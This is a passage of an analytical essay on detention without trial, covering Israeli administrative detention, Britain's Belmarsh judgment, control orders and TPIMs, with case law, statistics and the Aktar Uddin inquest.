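Israel has also detained a small number of Jewish citizens without trial, usually settlers suspected of planning attacks on Palestinians. In November 2024 the defence minister, Israel Katz, announced that he would stop using administrative detention orders against Jewish residents of the West Bank, as Israel National News and World Israel News reported. Katz said that the authorities could prosecute settlers suspected of crimes and use other preventive measures in other cases. Palestinians in the West Bank remained subject to administrative detention.

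Katz's reasoning follows the Supreme Court's rule that detention must be a last resort, and it is hard to see why that rule should apply to only one population. The government could argue that Palestinian armed groups are a larger threat and that informants inside them are in more danger. That might explain why it detains many more Palestinians than Jews, but not a policy that exempts every settler, however dangerous, and leaves thousands of Palestinians without the same chance to show that a milder measure would be enough.

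The two groups had received different treatment even before this. A security agency adviser told Krebs that the agency was more careful and precise with Israeli detainees, and state attorneys thought that judges reviewed those cases more strictly. In her sample, all 32 people whom the Court recorded as detained for more than two years were Palestinian or Lebanese.

### Hunger strikes

Some detainees have refused food to put pressure on the authorities. In 2016, when a hunger striker named al-Qeeq had become gravely ill, the Supreme Court suspended his detention instead of cancelling it. Human Rights Watch's *Israel atypical detention and typical judicial review* (2016), by a lawyer who had clerked at the Court, describes the strike as exceptional but the judicial review as "all too typical".

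Suspending a hunger striker's detention fits the rule that danger must be personal and current, because a man too weak to stand can hardly carry out an attack. But it also gives detainees an incentive to starve themselves. Al-Qeeq, who could not answer the secret evidence, could still change the Court's assessment of the danger by refusing food.

Khader Adnan, a 45-year-old father of nine, died in an Israeli prison on 2 May 2023 after 87 days without food. In a later article also called *The Secret Keepers* (2023), Krebs blames Israel's wider system of preventive detention for his death. Adnan had gone on hunger strike against administrative detention several times before. This time, though, military prosecutors had charged him, so his death is weaker evidence about detention without charge than his earlier strikes are.

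### The government's case and the Fourth Geneva Convention

Saar and Wahlhaus, who were legal advisers in the Israeli military, defend the practice. They call preventive detention highly effective against specific threats and describe its use outside open hostilities as an exceptional measure of last resort. They argue that human rights law permits security detention if the state follows fair procedures. The Hamas-led attack of 7 October 2023, which killed about 1,200 people in Israel, strengthened the government's argument that missing a real threat can be catastrophic.

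The Fourth Geneva Convention, which protects civilians under occupation, gives the government some support. It allows an occupying power to intern civilians for "imperative reasons of security", and Israel's military order uses almost the same words. The Convention also requires a right of appeal and regular review. The legal dispute is therefore more about how often Israel detains people without charge, and on what evidence, than about whether it may ever do so. Administrative detainees make up about a third of the prisoners in the Safa count, which makes it difficult to describe the measure as exceptional.

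The Convention also forbids an occupying power to forcibly transfer protected people out of the occupied territory. HaMoked argues that Israel violates this ban by holding most West Bank detainees in prisons inside Israel. Ofer, where Hamdan was held, is an exception because it is in the West Bank. Israel's Supreme Court has allowed the transfers because Israeli legislation permits them. The prisons can therefore hold these detainees under Israeli law, but a state cannot release itself from a treaty by passing a domestic law. Relatives from the West Bank need Israel's permission to enter the country before they can visit detainees held there.

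## The Belmarsh judgment on foreign terrorism suspects

Israel uses different detention laws for people from different places. Britain made a sharper distinction between December 2001 and March 2005, when it imprisoned foreign terrorism suspects without trial but had no power to do the same to British suspects. In December 2004 the Law Lords, then Britain's highest court, ruled that this breached the European Convention on Human Rights. The decision, *A and others v. Secretary of State for the Home Department*, is often called the Belmarsh judgment after the London prison where most of the men were first held.

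### Suspects whom Britain could neither deport nor hold

A government that considers a foreigner dangerous will usually try to deport him. In the 1990s the Home Secretary wanted to deport Karamjit Singh Chahal, a Sikh, to India on national security grounds. The European Court of Human Rights ruled in November 1996, by 12 votes to 7, that this would breach the Convention's ban on torture and inhuman treatment. According to The Independent's *Sikh's expulsion would breach human rights* (1996), the court held that the ban is absolute and protects terrorism suspects as much as anyone else. Britain therefore may not deport anyone to a country where he faces a real risk of torture.

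Britain also could not simply detain a foreign suspect it was unable to deport. In 1984 an English court held in Hardial Singh that the Home Secretary may detain someone awaiting deportation only for as long as it reasonably takes to remove him. Article 5 of the Convention, which protects liberty, allows this kind of detention only while officials are actively pursuing deportation. Chahal's detention of more than six years satisfied Article 5 because the authorities and courts were considering throughout whether he could be sent to India. Immigration law gives no ground for detaining someone whose removal is plainly impossible.

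After September 11 the government said that it faced this problem with several suspected supporters of al-Qaeda, and that it might be unable to prosecute them because of the criminal courts' rules of evidence and high standard of proof. One way to make deportation possible was to ask a suspect's home country to promise not to mistreat him. But in *Case of A. and Others v. the United Kingdom* (2009), the European Court of Human Rights found no sign that Britain had begun negotiating such promises with Algeria or Jordan before the end of 2003, two years after the first detentions.

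### Part 4 of the 2001 Act

The government introduced the Anti-terrorism, Crime and Security Bill on 12 November 2001. The House of Commons had three days to debate its 125 clauses, and it became law on 14 December. Part 4 of the Act let the Home Secretary certify a person as a "suspected international terrorist". He had to reasonably believe that the person's presence in Britain was a risk to national security, and reasonably suspect that the person was a terrorist, which included anyone who belonged to or supported an international terrorist group.

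The Home Secretary could then use immigration powers to detain the person, even if a treaty or a practical obstacle prevented removal indefinitely. Those powers did not apply to British citizens, so the Home Secretary could not detain them under Part 4.

A detainee could appeal to the Special Immigration Appeals Commission (SIAC), a tribunal of judges that could also consider closed material. SIAC had to cancel the certificate if it found no reasonable grounds for the belief or the suspicion. SIAC described this test as "some way short of proof even on the balance of probabilities", a lower standard than the one American judges apply to Guantánamo detainees. It reviewed each certificate after six months and then every three months. The Act set no limit on how long one person could be held, but the detention power would lapse unless Parliament renewed it each year, and would end in November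 2006 even if renewed.

Detainees were free to leave for any country that would admit them, but for most, the only one available was the country where they feared torture.

Ministers accepted that Part 4 might breach Article 5, so they derogated from it. A derogation must meet the tests of emergency and strict necessity and be consistent with the state's other duties under international law. No other European state derogated from Article 5 after September 11. Britain did not derogate from Article 14, which forbids discrimination in protecting Convention rights.

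### Sixteen detainees

The Home Secretary certified and detained 16 people under Part 4. Eleven of them later took their cases to the European Court of Human Rights, which gives the dates of their detention but not their names. Eight of them remained in prison or a secure hospital until March 2005. Three of these eight had been detained since 19 December 2001, almost three years and three months.

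Two of the eleven chose to leave Britain. One went to Morocco after three days. After nearly three months the other, who was born in Algeria, went to France, where officials questioned him and let him go. He had become a French citizen in May 2001 without telling the British authorities, so they had detained him as someone they could not deport, even though France would have had to admit him.

A third man stayed free until April 2002 because, according to a government witness, officials had lost one of his files. SIAC nevertheless upheld his certificate.

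SIAC cancelled only one of the 16 certificates, and the Home Secretary revoked another in 2004. Lord Carlile, the independent reviewer of Part 4, had read the secret evidence. In *Anti-Terrorism, Crime and Security Act 2001 Part IV Section 28 Review 2004* (Carlile, 2005), he concluded that there were strong grounds for suspecting every detainee whose case he had examined. His opinion supports the government, but he was applying the Act's test of suspicion and belief and did not find that the men would have taken part in attacks.

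The effect of detention on the men's health was also disputed. In October 2004 eight psychiatrists, working at the request of the detainees' lawyers, reported that indefinite detention had caused or seriously worsened mental illness in all the men. A psychiatrist instructed by the government replied that they had relied too heavily on what the men told them. The Council of Europe's committee against torture, which neither side had hired, visited in 2004 and found that detention had caused mental disorders in most of the detainees. The government rejected that finding.

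### Was there an emergency?

Nine Law Lords heard the case instead of the usual five. Two lower courts had already disagreed about it.

| Question | SIAC, July 2002 | Court of Appeal, October 2002 | House of Lords, December 2004 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Was there an emergency threatening the life of the nation? | Yes | Yes | Yes, by eight to one |
| Was the detention strictly required? | Yes | Yes | No |
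| Did it discriminate unlawfully? | Yes | No | Yes |

The government's evidence of an emergency was general. Ministers had told Parliament in October 2001 that they had no immediate intelligence of a specific threat to Britain. Lord Hope accepted that an attack was not yet imminent, but thought the danger of mass casualties was itself an emergency, since an attack might come without warning. Lord Bingham, who gave the leading judgment, and Lord Scott agreed that there was an emergency, but only with considerable hesitation.

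The majority relied heavily on the judgment of ministers. The solicitor Stephen Grosz explains in the Law Gazette's *The incompatibility of indefinite detention* that these judges saw the existence of an emergency as an essentially political question, which courts are poorly equipped to review except in the clearest cases. American judges similarly accepted the executive's view that hostilities with al-Qaeda were continuing.

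Lord Hoffmann disagreed. He accepted that there was credible evidence of a serious terrorist threat, but said that terrorism did not threaten "our institutions of government or our existence as a civil community". The real threat to the life of the nation, he wrote, "comes not from terrorism but from laws such as these". In his view, no derogation was possible, so he would have allowed the appeal without deciding whether the detention was proportionate.

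In July 2005 four suicide bombers killed 52 people in London. The attack showed that the government had been right about the danger. It does not refute Hoffmann, who had expected that terrorists might kill many people but thought the nation would survive. His argument is open to doubt because the Convention does not clearly require a threat to a country's institutions, and the European Court had accepted emergencies in earlier cases where institutions were not at such risk.

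### Was detention strictly required?

The Attorney General argued that Parliament and ministers should also decide what response the threat required. Seven Law Lords rejected this argument. Bingham answered that Parliament itself had told the courts to protect Convention rights, so it was wrong to call their review undemocratic. Hope said that any interference with liberty must receive "the fullest and most anxious scrutiny".

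The Belmarsh judgment was a large change from the law during the Second World War. The Singapore Academy of Law's *Terrorism and Human Rights* (2006) cites *Liversedge v. Anderson* (1942), in which the House of Lords held that the Home Secretary did not have to give any reason for detaining a citizen he considered hostile.

The majority's main argument starts from the fact, which the government did not dispute, that some of the suspected terrorists were British. Bingham cited an intelligence estimate that more than a thousand people from Britain had attended training camps in Afghanistan over five years. A committee of senior politicians chaired by Lord Newton had reported in December 2003 that nearly half of the people under investigation for involvement in international terrorism were British nationals. There may have been fewer dangerous British suspects than foreign ones, but nobody claimed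 that the British ones posed a different kind of threat.

Part 4 left these people at liberty, so the authorities were presumably using other methods on them, such as surveillance. If those methods were enough for a British suspect, they should also have been enough for an equally dangerous foreign one, and detaining the foreigner was not strictly required. If they were not enough, Part 4 did not deal with a large part of the emergency that was supposed to justify it.

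The government's own statements strengthened the argument. In its February 2004 reply to the Newton committee, the government called detaining citizens "a very grave step" and thought that such draconian powers would be hard to defend. It considered the distinction between foreigners and citizens justifiable because the two groups have different rights and responsibilities. Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights answered that both have the same fundamental right to liberty.

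The inference has a gap, because the authorities may be able to watch some suspects but not all of them. Suppose there are 20 foreign and 20 British suspects, all equally dangerous, and the Security Service can watch only 20 people around the clock. If the government detains the foreigners, the Service can watch every British suspect. Its success with those 20 would not prove that it could have managed all 40.

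The government later made a similar argument at the European Court, saying that dealing with foreigners first had allowed it to free resources for the lesser threat from citizens. It produced no evidence that persuaded the judges. Even a real shortage of surveillance officers would justify detaining only the most dangerous suspects, whatever their nationality.

Bingham also cited a detainee whom SIAC had released on bail in April 2004 because he was severely mentally ill. The man had to stay at home, wear an electronic tag, telephone a security company five times a day and do without a computer or mobile phone. Bingham found it hard to see why such conditions would not prevent terrorist activity. The example is weaker than it seems, because SIAC had judged the risk manageable in view of the man's illness. The conditions also amounted to house arrest, so they are better evidence that he did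 not need to be in prison than that he could safely have been free.

The suspects' freedom to leave the country also weakened the government's case. SIAC had thought it showed that the measure was properly tailored, because a suspect who left was no longer in Britain. The Law Lords replied that a dangerous terrorist could continue his work from France. Letting him go there makes sense if the aim is to control immigration, but much less if it is to prevent attacks. Finally, the majority objected that the Act was too broad, since its wording could cover supporters of groups that had nothing to do with the al-Qaeda emergency.

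Lord Walker dissented. He would have given ministers and Parliament more latitude, and thought the measure proportionate because the Act contained safeguards and the Home Secretary had used it against so few people. The small number suggests restraint, but it also weakens the claim that detention was essential, because it is hard to believe that the authorities could watch many British suspects but not 16 more people.

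### Did the law discriminate?

To decide whether a law discriminates, a court has to choose whom to compare. The government compared the detainees with other foreigners, whom it could deport. It argued British citizens were in a different position because they had a right to live in Britain, while the detainees only had a right not to be sent somewhere dangerous. The Court of Appeal had accepted this argument.

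The Law Lords compared the detainees with British terrorism suspects, whom Britain also could not remove. The government's comparison would have been right for an immigration measure, but Part 4 was meant to protect the public from attack, and a suspect's nationality is a poor guide to whether he will carry one out. The majority therefore found a breach of Article 14. The discrimination was also a separate ground for rejecting the derogation, because a measure that violates a state's international duties on equality is inconsistent with its other obligations.

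Part 4 applied only to foreign nationals. Three of the four London bombers were born in Britain, so it could not have been used against them, whatever the authorities had known about them.

### Why the ruling freed nobody

The Law Lords quashed the derogation order, which a minister had made. They could not strike down Part 4, because British courts cannot annul an Act of Parliament. Under the Human Rights Act 1998 they could only make a declaration of incompatibility, a formal finding that a statute breaches Convention rights. Such a statute remains in force, and officials can lawfully keep using it until Parliament changes the law.

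The men who won therefore stayed in custody and had no right to compensation in the British courts. On 28 February 2005, more than ten weeks after the judgment, SIAC reviewed one detainee's certificate and upheld it. By contrast, American judges could begin hearing Guantánamo cases after *Boumediene* without waiting for a new law.

The declaration still put the government under pressure. If it did nothing, the detainees could go to the European Court, which later agreed that the detention of nine of the eleven had been unlawful. Part 4 was also due to expire in mid-March 2005. To keep the men in prison after that, ministers would have had to ask both Houses of Parliament to renew a power that the country's highest court had just condemned. The expiry date may have mattered as much as the declaration, since it meant the government could not keep the power by doing nothing.

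On 26 January 2005 the Home Secretary, Charles Clarke, announced that he would replace detention with control orders, which could apply to both British and foreign suspects. Parliament passed the Prevention of Terrorism Act, and the remaining detainees left custody on 10 and 11 March, twelve weeks after the judgment. They immediately became subject to control orders. The new Act repealed the detention powers on 14 March, and Britain withdrew its derogation two days later.

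In August 2005, the government again detained seven of the eleven men, taking them into immigration custody to deport them. It had negotiated with Algeria and Jordan over their treatment and could now argue that it was actively pursuing deportation, as the *Chahal* judgment required.

### Equal treatment by restricting citizens

A government can end discrimination by treating the favoured group worse. SIAC almost suggested this in 2002, when it wrote that the derogation "ought rationally to extend to all irremovable suspected international terrorists". Carlile called Clarke's proposal a "mathematically accurate response" to the finding of discrimination and warned that it could expose far more people to restrictions, including suspects connected with Northern Ireland, animal rights extremism and Sikh or Tamil separatism.

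Extending a power to citizens also makes it harder to challenge. The Law Lords' central argument compared the detainees with equally dangerous people whom the government was managing without detention. That comparison isn't possible when a law covers everyone. Carlile expected house arrest under the new law to need another derogation, and he expected this one to be far more likely to survive in the British courts.

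Equal treatment alone would not satisfy the judgment. Any new derogation would still have to be strictly required, so a court could ask whether a milder measure would be enough for the particular suspect. There is also a political reason to insist on equality. Ministers had been willing to imprison foreigners indefinitely while calling the same power over citizens draconian. When they had to write a law for both, they proposed a range of restrictions instead of prison. The Law Lords' criticism of detention as disproportionate also pushed them towards a milder law, so equality was not the only cause.

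Hoffmann declined to rely on discrimination because he did not want to suggest that the government could fix the law by extending it to British citizens. His approach would have protected everyone from detention under a derogation, but it would also have prevented the government from derogating even if it faced a credible threat of mass killing.

Foreign and British suspects could also receive equal treatment in a criminal court. Carlile preferred prosecution wherever possible and proposed a new offence of knowingly assisting terrorism. He also wanted prosecutors to be allowed to use intercepted telephone calls as evidence. He noted that an official inquiry in 1996 had found at least 20 cases in which such evidence would have allowed a prosecution for serious crimes. In 2006 Parliament made it an offence to prepare an act of terrorism, but it kept control orders and the ban on intercept evidence.

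## Control orders and TPIMs in Britain

Under the Prevention of Terrorism Act 2005, the Home Secretary could make a control order against anyone he reasonably suspected of involvement in terrorism if he considered the order necessary to protect the public. Except in an emergency, he first needed permission from a High Court judge, who could refuse only if the Home Secretary's decision was "obviously flawed". A full hearing, with closed material and special advocates, came later.

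The Act listed restrictions that the Home Secretary could impose, such as curfews, electronic tags, and limits on work, travel, telephones and contacts. According to the Home Office's *Post-Legislative Scrutiny of the Terrorism Prevention and Investigation Measures Act 2011* (2016), he could also impose any other obligation he considered necessary to prevent or restrict a suspect's involvement in terrorism. An order lasted 12 months, and he could renew it without limit. Breaking a condition, such as a curfew, without a reasonable excuse was a crime punishable by up to five years in prison, even if prosecutors could not charge the suspect with terrorism.

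Fifty-two men lived under control orders before the system ended in December 2011. The first were all foreigners, mostly former detainees. By February 2012, when TPIMs had replaced the last orders, all nine people under restriction were British citizens.

### The 18-hour curfew

The Act also provided for a harsher control order that could amount to house arrest. Only a court could make one, and Britain would again have had to derogate from Article 5 of the European Convention. No government ever tried to use this power, so ordinary control orders had to restrict a suspect's liberty without depriving him of it.

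The European Court of Human Rights held in 1980 that the difference between restricting someone's liberty and depriving them of it is one of degree. Italy had confined a suspected mafioso, Michele Guzzardi, to a small part of an island for 16 months. The court found that this deprived him of his liberty, even though he was not in a cell, because he had so little space, so few people to talk to and so much supervision.

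In *Secretary of State for the Home Department v. JJ* (2007), the Law Lords applied this approach to six foreign suspects. According to the judgment, each man lived in a one-bedroom flat, usually in an area he did not know, and had to stay inside from 4 pm until 10 am. He telephoned the company that monitored his tag before going out in the morning and again when he came home. During the six hours between curfews, he could shop, see a doctor or visit an officially approved mosque, but only within a set urban area. He needed permission to arrange to meet anyone. He had a landline but no mobile phone or internet connection, and anyone who wanted to visit had to send the Home Office their personal details and proof of identity. The police could search the flat at any time.

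The Law Lords decided by three votes to two that this was a deprivation of liberty. Lord Bingham considered the combined effect of the conditions. Few people would visit a terrorism suspect on those terms, so the curfew left each man alone for 18 hours a day, indefinitely. Lord Hoffmann, who had written strongly against detention in the Belmarsh case, dissented. He thought Article 5 should cover only imprisonment and conditions very close to it, and that men who could walk around a town for six hours a day were not prisoners.

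Hoffmann's narrow reading of Article 5 fitted his belief that the Convention forbids detention without trial almost absolutely, since an absolute rule is easier to defend if its scope is narrow. But under this reading a government could take away most of a suspect's normal life without engaging Article 5. Other Convention rights, such as the right to family life, would still have applied, though these allow the state to interfere for reasons of national security.

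The Home Secretary had no power to deprive anyone of liberty by an ordinary control order, so the courts quashed all six. On the same day, the Law Lords found curfews of 12 and 14 hours lawful in two other cases. The man with the 12-hour curfew lived at home with his wife and children. Lord Brown, one of the majority in *JJ*, suggested a limit of 16 hours. His colleagues did not adopt a number, but the Home Office came to treat 16 hours as a safe maximum.

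### Sixteen hours, 150 miles from home

A fixed limit on curfew hours would have let the Home Office make an order's other conditions as harsh as it liked. The Supreme Court, which replaced the Law Lords in 2009, prevented this in *Secretary of State for the Home Department v. AP* (2010).

AP was an Ethiopian who had lived in London. The Home Secretary moved him to a town in the Midlands about 150 miles away and put him under a 16-hour curfew. He knew nobody there, and his family found it hard to visit. The trial judge thought that the curfew alone would have been lawful but that the isolation made the control order a deprivation of liberty. The Court of Appeal disagreed, partly because it thought the family could have made more effort to travel.

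All seven Supreme Court justices sided with the trial judge. They held that a judge may consider how a move actually affects a suspect, including his family's difficulties in reaching him, unless the family is being unreasonable. Lord Brown added that a control order with a 16-hour curfew would be unlawful only if its other conditions were "unusually destructive" of the life the suspect might otherwise have had.

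The ruling protects suspects with close families better than those who were already alone. A man with no relatives or friends loses less when the government moves him, so a judge is less likely to find that the move has destroyed the life he had. The ruling also left relocation itself lawful, and the government kept using it until the control order system ended.

### The five conditions for a TPIM

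A coalition government took office in 2010 and reviewed these powers. Its replacement, the Terrorism Prevention and Investigation Measures Act, came into force on 15 December 2011. The Home Secretary can serve a TPIM notice only if five conditions are met:

- **A.** The Home Secretary reasonably believes that the person is, or has been, involved in terrorism-related activity. (Parliament has changed this test twice.)
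- **B.** Some or all of that activity is "new".
- **C.** The Home Secretary reasonably considers the notice necessary to protect the public from terrorism.
- **D.** The Home Secretary reasonably considers the particular measures necessary to prevent or restrict the person's involvement in terrorism.
- **E.** A High Court judge has given permission or, in an urgent case, the Home Secretary refers the notice to the court immediately afterwards.

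Condition B requires new terrorism-related activity, but for a first notice, activity from any time counts as new. Once a notice has run its full term, the Home Secretary needs evidence of terrorism-related activity since that notice began to impose another, whereas a control order could continue year after year on the same evidence.

The Home Secretary must also choose from a closed list of measures. The original Act's list included an overnight curfew but dropped the power to move someone to a distant town without consent. The government kept a harsher emergency bill in reserve, which would have allowed 16-hour curfews and a total ban on computers and mobile phones, but had not used it by October 2016.

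At the permission stage, the judge still asks only whether the decision is "obviously flawed". A full review follows automatically unless the suspect wants it stopped, and the judge can then quash the notice or individual measures. According to the Home Office, judges had upheld every notice they had reviewed by October 2016, but had changed particular measures in a minority of cases.

That record is reassuring only if the reviews were thorough. In *The Terrorism Acts in 2024*, Hall (2026) calls it well established that courts "only lightly question" the facts behind the government's assessments of national security risk, and he includes TPIMs in this criticism. Hall was the independent reviewer of terrorism legislation until November 2026 and could see secret files. He was impressed by the care that ministers and police took, but he worried that a careful official can still start from a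 mistaken fact, and that a judge who does not examine the fact will not find the mistake.

Some challenges also end without a ruling. Hansard's *Terrorism Prevention and Investigation Measures* (2025) records that the Home Secretary agreed in December 2024 to quash one person's notice and make a new one, but it gives no reason.

### Changes since 2011

| | Control orders, 2005 | TPIMs, 2011 | From 2015 | From 2021 |
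|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test of involvement | Reasonable suspicion | Reasonable belief | Balance of probabilities | Reasonable belief |
| Time limit | None | Two years | Two years | Five years |
| Relocation without consent | Yes | No | Up to 200 miles | Up to 200 miles |
| Hours at home | No fixed limit, but about 16 after *JJ* | Overnight | Overnight | Any specified hours, within Article 5 |

The 2015 changes came after fighters began returning from Syria and Iraq. David Anderson, then the independent reviewer, had recommended a higher test of involvement and stronger powers over where suspects live, and the government accepted both. Parliament also narrowed the definition of terrorism-related activity, so that it no longer covered helping someone who was merely encouraging terrorism. But it made travel bans stricter, and a person who goes abroad in breach of a notice can no longer use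 a reasonable excuse as a defence.

The next changes followed attacks by convicted terrorists released from prison, at Fishmongers' Hall in 2019 and Streatham in 2020. Ministers first proposed a return to the reasonable suspicion test, with no time limit on the restrictions. Hall doubted that a lower test was needed, and peers objected to indefinite restrictions. The government settled for reasonable belief and a five-year limit, which applies only to notices served after the change.

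There is little evidence in the number of notices that the higher test was an obstacle. One notice was in force in February 2015, when Parliament raised the test, and six were in force by August 2016. The lower test has not led to many more notices.

The Crime and Policing Act 2026 made two further changes. Since 2015 the Home Secretary had been able to ban firearms, offensive weapons and explosives, but could ban an ordinary knife only by showing that the person intended to use it as a weapon. Hall called for "urgent changes" to this rule in a report covered by Jacques (2024) in *Terrorism legislation ‘inadequate’ for those travelling abroad, says Independent Reviewer*. He recommended a power to ban unauthorised knives and other bladed articles. Ministers went further and took a power to ban any item that could be used to cause injury, according to the government's factsheet *Crime and Policing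 Act 2026* (2026).

Hall's narrower proposal dealt with an obvious gap, because a kitchen knife can kill. The wider power could also cover a hammer or a bottle of bleach. A person under a notice can ask for an exception, but needs officials' agreement before doing some ordinary household jobs. Possessing a banned item without permission is a crime. The 2026 Act also makes clear that police may inspect and copy material in a person's online accounts, as well as on the device itself, to check compliance with restrictions on electronic communication.

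### Living under a notice

A day under a TPIM can be much freer than the one in *JJ*. The person must normally be allowed a landline, a computer with a fixed internet connection and a mobile phone without internet access. Officials cannot impose restrictions outside the statutory list. Even so, a TPIM notice can control most parts of an ordinary day.

A person under strict measures may have to live in a government flat up to 200 miles from home. They must keep their electronic tag charged and may have to report to a police station. They may need permission to see certain people, take a job or start a course, and must stay away from places named in the notice. Officials can limit them to one bank account and restrict how much cash they hold. They may also have to attend appointments with a probation officer or other official and be back at the flat by a set hour.

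Officials often adjust these rules. In the first year they made 64 changes to the measures imposed on about ten people. This can show flexibility, since a new job or a sick relative may require a change, but it also means that someone under a notice must keep asking the state for permission to deal with events that other people handle themselves.

The Home Secretary can revoke a TPIM notice while the person is in custody and revive it on release, so time in prison does not necessarily count towards the notice's time limit. Someone who spends one year under a five-year notice, then two years in prison for breaching it, could therefore have four years of restrictions left.

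### Absconding and surveillance

Seven of the 52 men under control orders absconded, all in 2006 and 2007. One was Cerie Bullivant, a British student who disappeared in May 2007 and gave himself up about five weeks later. A jury acquitted him of breaching his order, and in early 2008 a High Court judge quashed the order because there were no reasonable grounds to suspect him. His case shows that absconding did not prove an order was justified.

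Two of the first ten people under TPIMs also disappeared. Ibrahim Magag left London in December 2012. He had lived outside London under a control order but returned when the new Act ended compulsory relocation. Mohammed Ahmed Mohamed entered a London mosque in November 2013 and left disguised in a burka.

Ministers' critics blamed the escapes on the end of relocation, and Anderson later concluded that restoring it would make absconding less likely and separate suspects from their associates. The escapes alone are weak evidence that ending relocation was to blame. Even if people under TPIMs had absconded at the overall control order rate of 7 in 52, there would have been about a 40% chance of two or more of the first ten doing so. The stronger evidence is that nobody absconded from a control order after mid-2007, when the government could still relocate suspects, and that Magag's old address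 would have put him far from his London contacts.

A notice is supposed to reduce the need for surveillance because officers can rely partly on a tag and a curfew. Anderson thought TPIMs could free resources for other urgent cases, but they do not replace surveillance. When the government gave up relocation in 2011, it promised the police and the Security Service extra money, reportedly tens of millions of pounds, to watch suspects more closely. It did not publish enough detail to show what each case cost or how much a notice saved.

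No one is publicly known to have carried out an attack in Britain while under a control order or TPIM. This could mean that the restrictions worked, but it would also be likely if few of these people had been planning an attack. None of the nine people who absconded is publicly known to have attacked Britain either.

### Prosecution

The police must consult prosecutors before the Home Secretary imposes a TPIM notice. A Crown Prosecution Service lawyer reads the evidence and relevant intelligence, and officials consider a notice only if the lawyer thinks a prosecution is not feasible. A senior detective stays on each case because new evidence may appear. Anderson found no reluctance to prosecute.

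The Home Office concedes, however, that a TPIM notice can make prosecution less likely, because it disrupts the conduct that might have produced evidence. A suspect who cannot meet his associates or use a smartphone has less chance to plan an attack, which leaves detectives less evidence to collect. In 2014 Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights found no evidence that TPIMs had helped to convict anyone of terrorism, and suggested removing the word "investigation" from their name.

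Prosecutors have had more success with breaches of these measures. A conviction for a breach does not show that the original suspicion was right, though the breach itself may matter a great deal if it was, for example, a secret meeting with a bomb-maker.

Anderson thought the two-year limit gave the authorities an incentive to build a criminal case, because they would soon lose the alternative. He also mentioned the work each notice required as an incentive. Parliament weakened the first incentive in 2021 by extending the limit to five years.

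### Families and mental health

Control orders also restricted the families of the men subject to them, even though the families were not suspects themselves. A wife's friends might need Home Office approval to visit her at home, and a ban on internet access could prevent children from doing homework online. When men were relocated, some wives had to choose between moving with them to an unfamiliar town and staying near their own relatives.

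The effects on mental health are harder to separate from those of earlier illness, imprisonment and the suspicion itself. In 2015 a judge ordered the removal of an electronic tag from a mentally ill man known as DD, who believed it contained a bomb. Tagging was a routine security measure, but DD's tag had become degrading treatment, which the Convention forbids absolutely.

Aktar Uddin, an east London builder, died in his cell at Wandsworth prison on Christmas Day 2021. IBTimes UK's *Prisoner With No Terror Convictions Died After 'Unintentionally Cruel' TPIM Treatment* (2026) reports that he had more than 20 previous convictions, none for terrorism. In January 2020, officers arrested him in front of his sister, who had come to meet him as he left prison after another sentence, and the authorities sent him to the West Midlands under a TPIM notice, according to Putney.news' *Arrested at the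 prison gate in front of his sister* (2026).

Uddin, who had a drug addiction, exceeded the cash withdrawal limit in his TPIM notice 12 times and spent much of the money on drugs. In February 2020 he received a two-year sentence for the breaches. Limiting cash makes sense for someone who might finance terrorism, but it meant that Uddin committed terrorism-related offences by withdrawing money for drugs. He insisted that he was not a terrorist and believed the notice was a response to reckless things he had said while on drugs. The intelligence remains secret, so outsiders cannot tell whether he was right.

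In the weeks before his death, Uddin was due for release and feared that the Home Secretary would reimpose the notice. He expected to be arrested again at the prison gate, and thought his addiction would make him break the rules again. He had reason to worry, because he had spent only a few weeks under the notice before going to prison, and most of its term could have remained.

In October 2026 an inquest jury found that the notice had substantially affected Uddin's mental state and that his fear of its return had also affected him. The jury could not determine whether he had meant to die. The prison service did not know what the notice involved, so it gave him unsuitable support, and the governor accepted that this had led to "unintentionally cruel" treatment. The coroner, Bernard Richmond, said that the state had carefully assessed the risk Uddin posed to others, but that he had seen "nothing"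 on the risk to Uddin himself.

The evidence is mixed. A psychiatrist who saw Uddin in February 2021 found no sign of psychosis or severe depression, but that was ten months before he died. The Prisons and Probation Ombudsman concluded that staff could not reasonably have predicted what he did, but did not investigate the notice. The jury's findings are therefore the best public evidence of the notice's effect on him. Richmond said he would write to the government about the risk to other people under TPIMs.

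### Are milder powers used more readily?

An official who would hesitate to imprison someone without trial may be more willing to impose a curfew. If so, a milder power could do more harm in total because it would be used on more people, including more who are wrongly suspected. The British figures give this argument only limited support.

| Power | Period | People affected | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|
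| Detention under Part 4 | December 2001 to March 2005 | 16 | 4.9 |
| Control orders | March 2005 to December 2011 | 52 | 7.7 |
| TPIMs | December 2011 to December 2022 | 31 | 2.8 |

The TPIM total comes from the factsheet *Crime and Policing Act 2026*. Some people appear in more than one row, including at least eight of the former detainees.

The increase after 2005 fits the argument, but control orders also applied to British citizens. By the Newton committee's figures, including citizens nearly doubled the number of possible targets, while the annual rate rose by less than 60%. TPIMs were milder still, at least at first, but the government used them much less.

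The number in force has also stayed small. The figures below for 2024 and 2025 come from UK Parliament's *Terrorism Prevention and Investigation Measures (1 March 2024 to 31 May 2024)* (2024), Hansard and the Home Office.

| Date | TPIM notices in force |
|---|---|
| 29 February 2012 | 9 |
| 30 November 2012 | 10 |
| 30 November 2013 | 8 |
| 28 February 2014 | 0 |
| 28 February 2015 | 1 |
| 31 August 2016 | 6 |
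| 31 May 2024 | 1 |
| 28 February 2025 | 3 |
| 30 November 2025 | 2 |

The number of notices fell to zero because those imposed in early 2012 reached the two-year limit. The government had to let them end whether or not it still considered the men dangerous. Anderson attributed the lack of new notices to successful prosecutions, deportations and other ways of disrupting terrorism, and said the sparing use of notices was "no cause for regret".

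Prosecution remains much more important than TPIMs. Police made 255 terrorism-related arrests in 2025, excluding those linked to the banned protest group Palestine Action, according to the Home Office's *Counter-terrorism disruptive powers report 2025* (2026). Many of those arrested will never have been candidates for a TPIM, but the comparison roughly shows how rarely the government uses one.

The work involved probably explains some of this restraint. A TPIM needs a prosecutor's advice, a judge's permission, a detective, quarterly reviews and often a flat for the suspect. An Israeli commander can sign a detention order first and defend it to a judge days later. Although a TPIM is milder for the suspect than detention, it can be more work for the state, which gives officials a reason to save it for cases they consider serious.

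The argument about mild powers applies better to individual restrictions than to the decision to impose a notice. Parliament restored relocation in 2015 as an option for cases that needed it. By August 2016 the Home Secretary had relocated all six people under notices. All six may have needed to move, but adding a restriction to an existing notice takes much less effort than starting a new case.

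## How much of a secret case a suspect must be told

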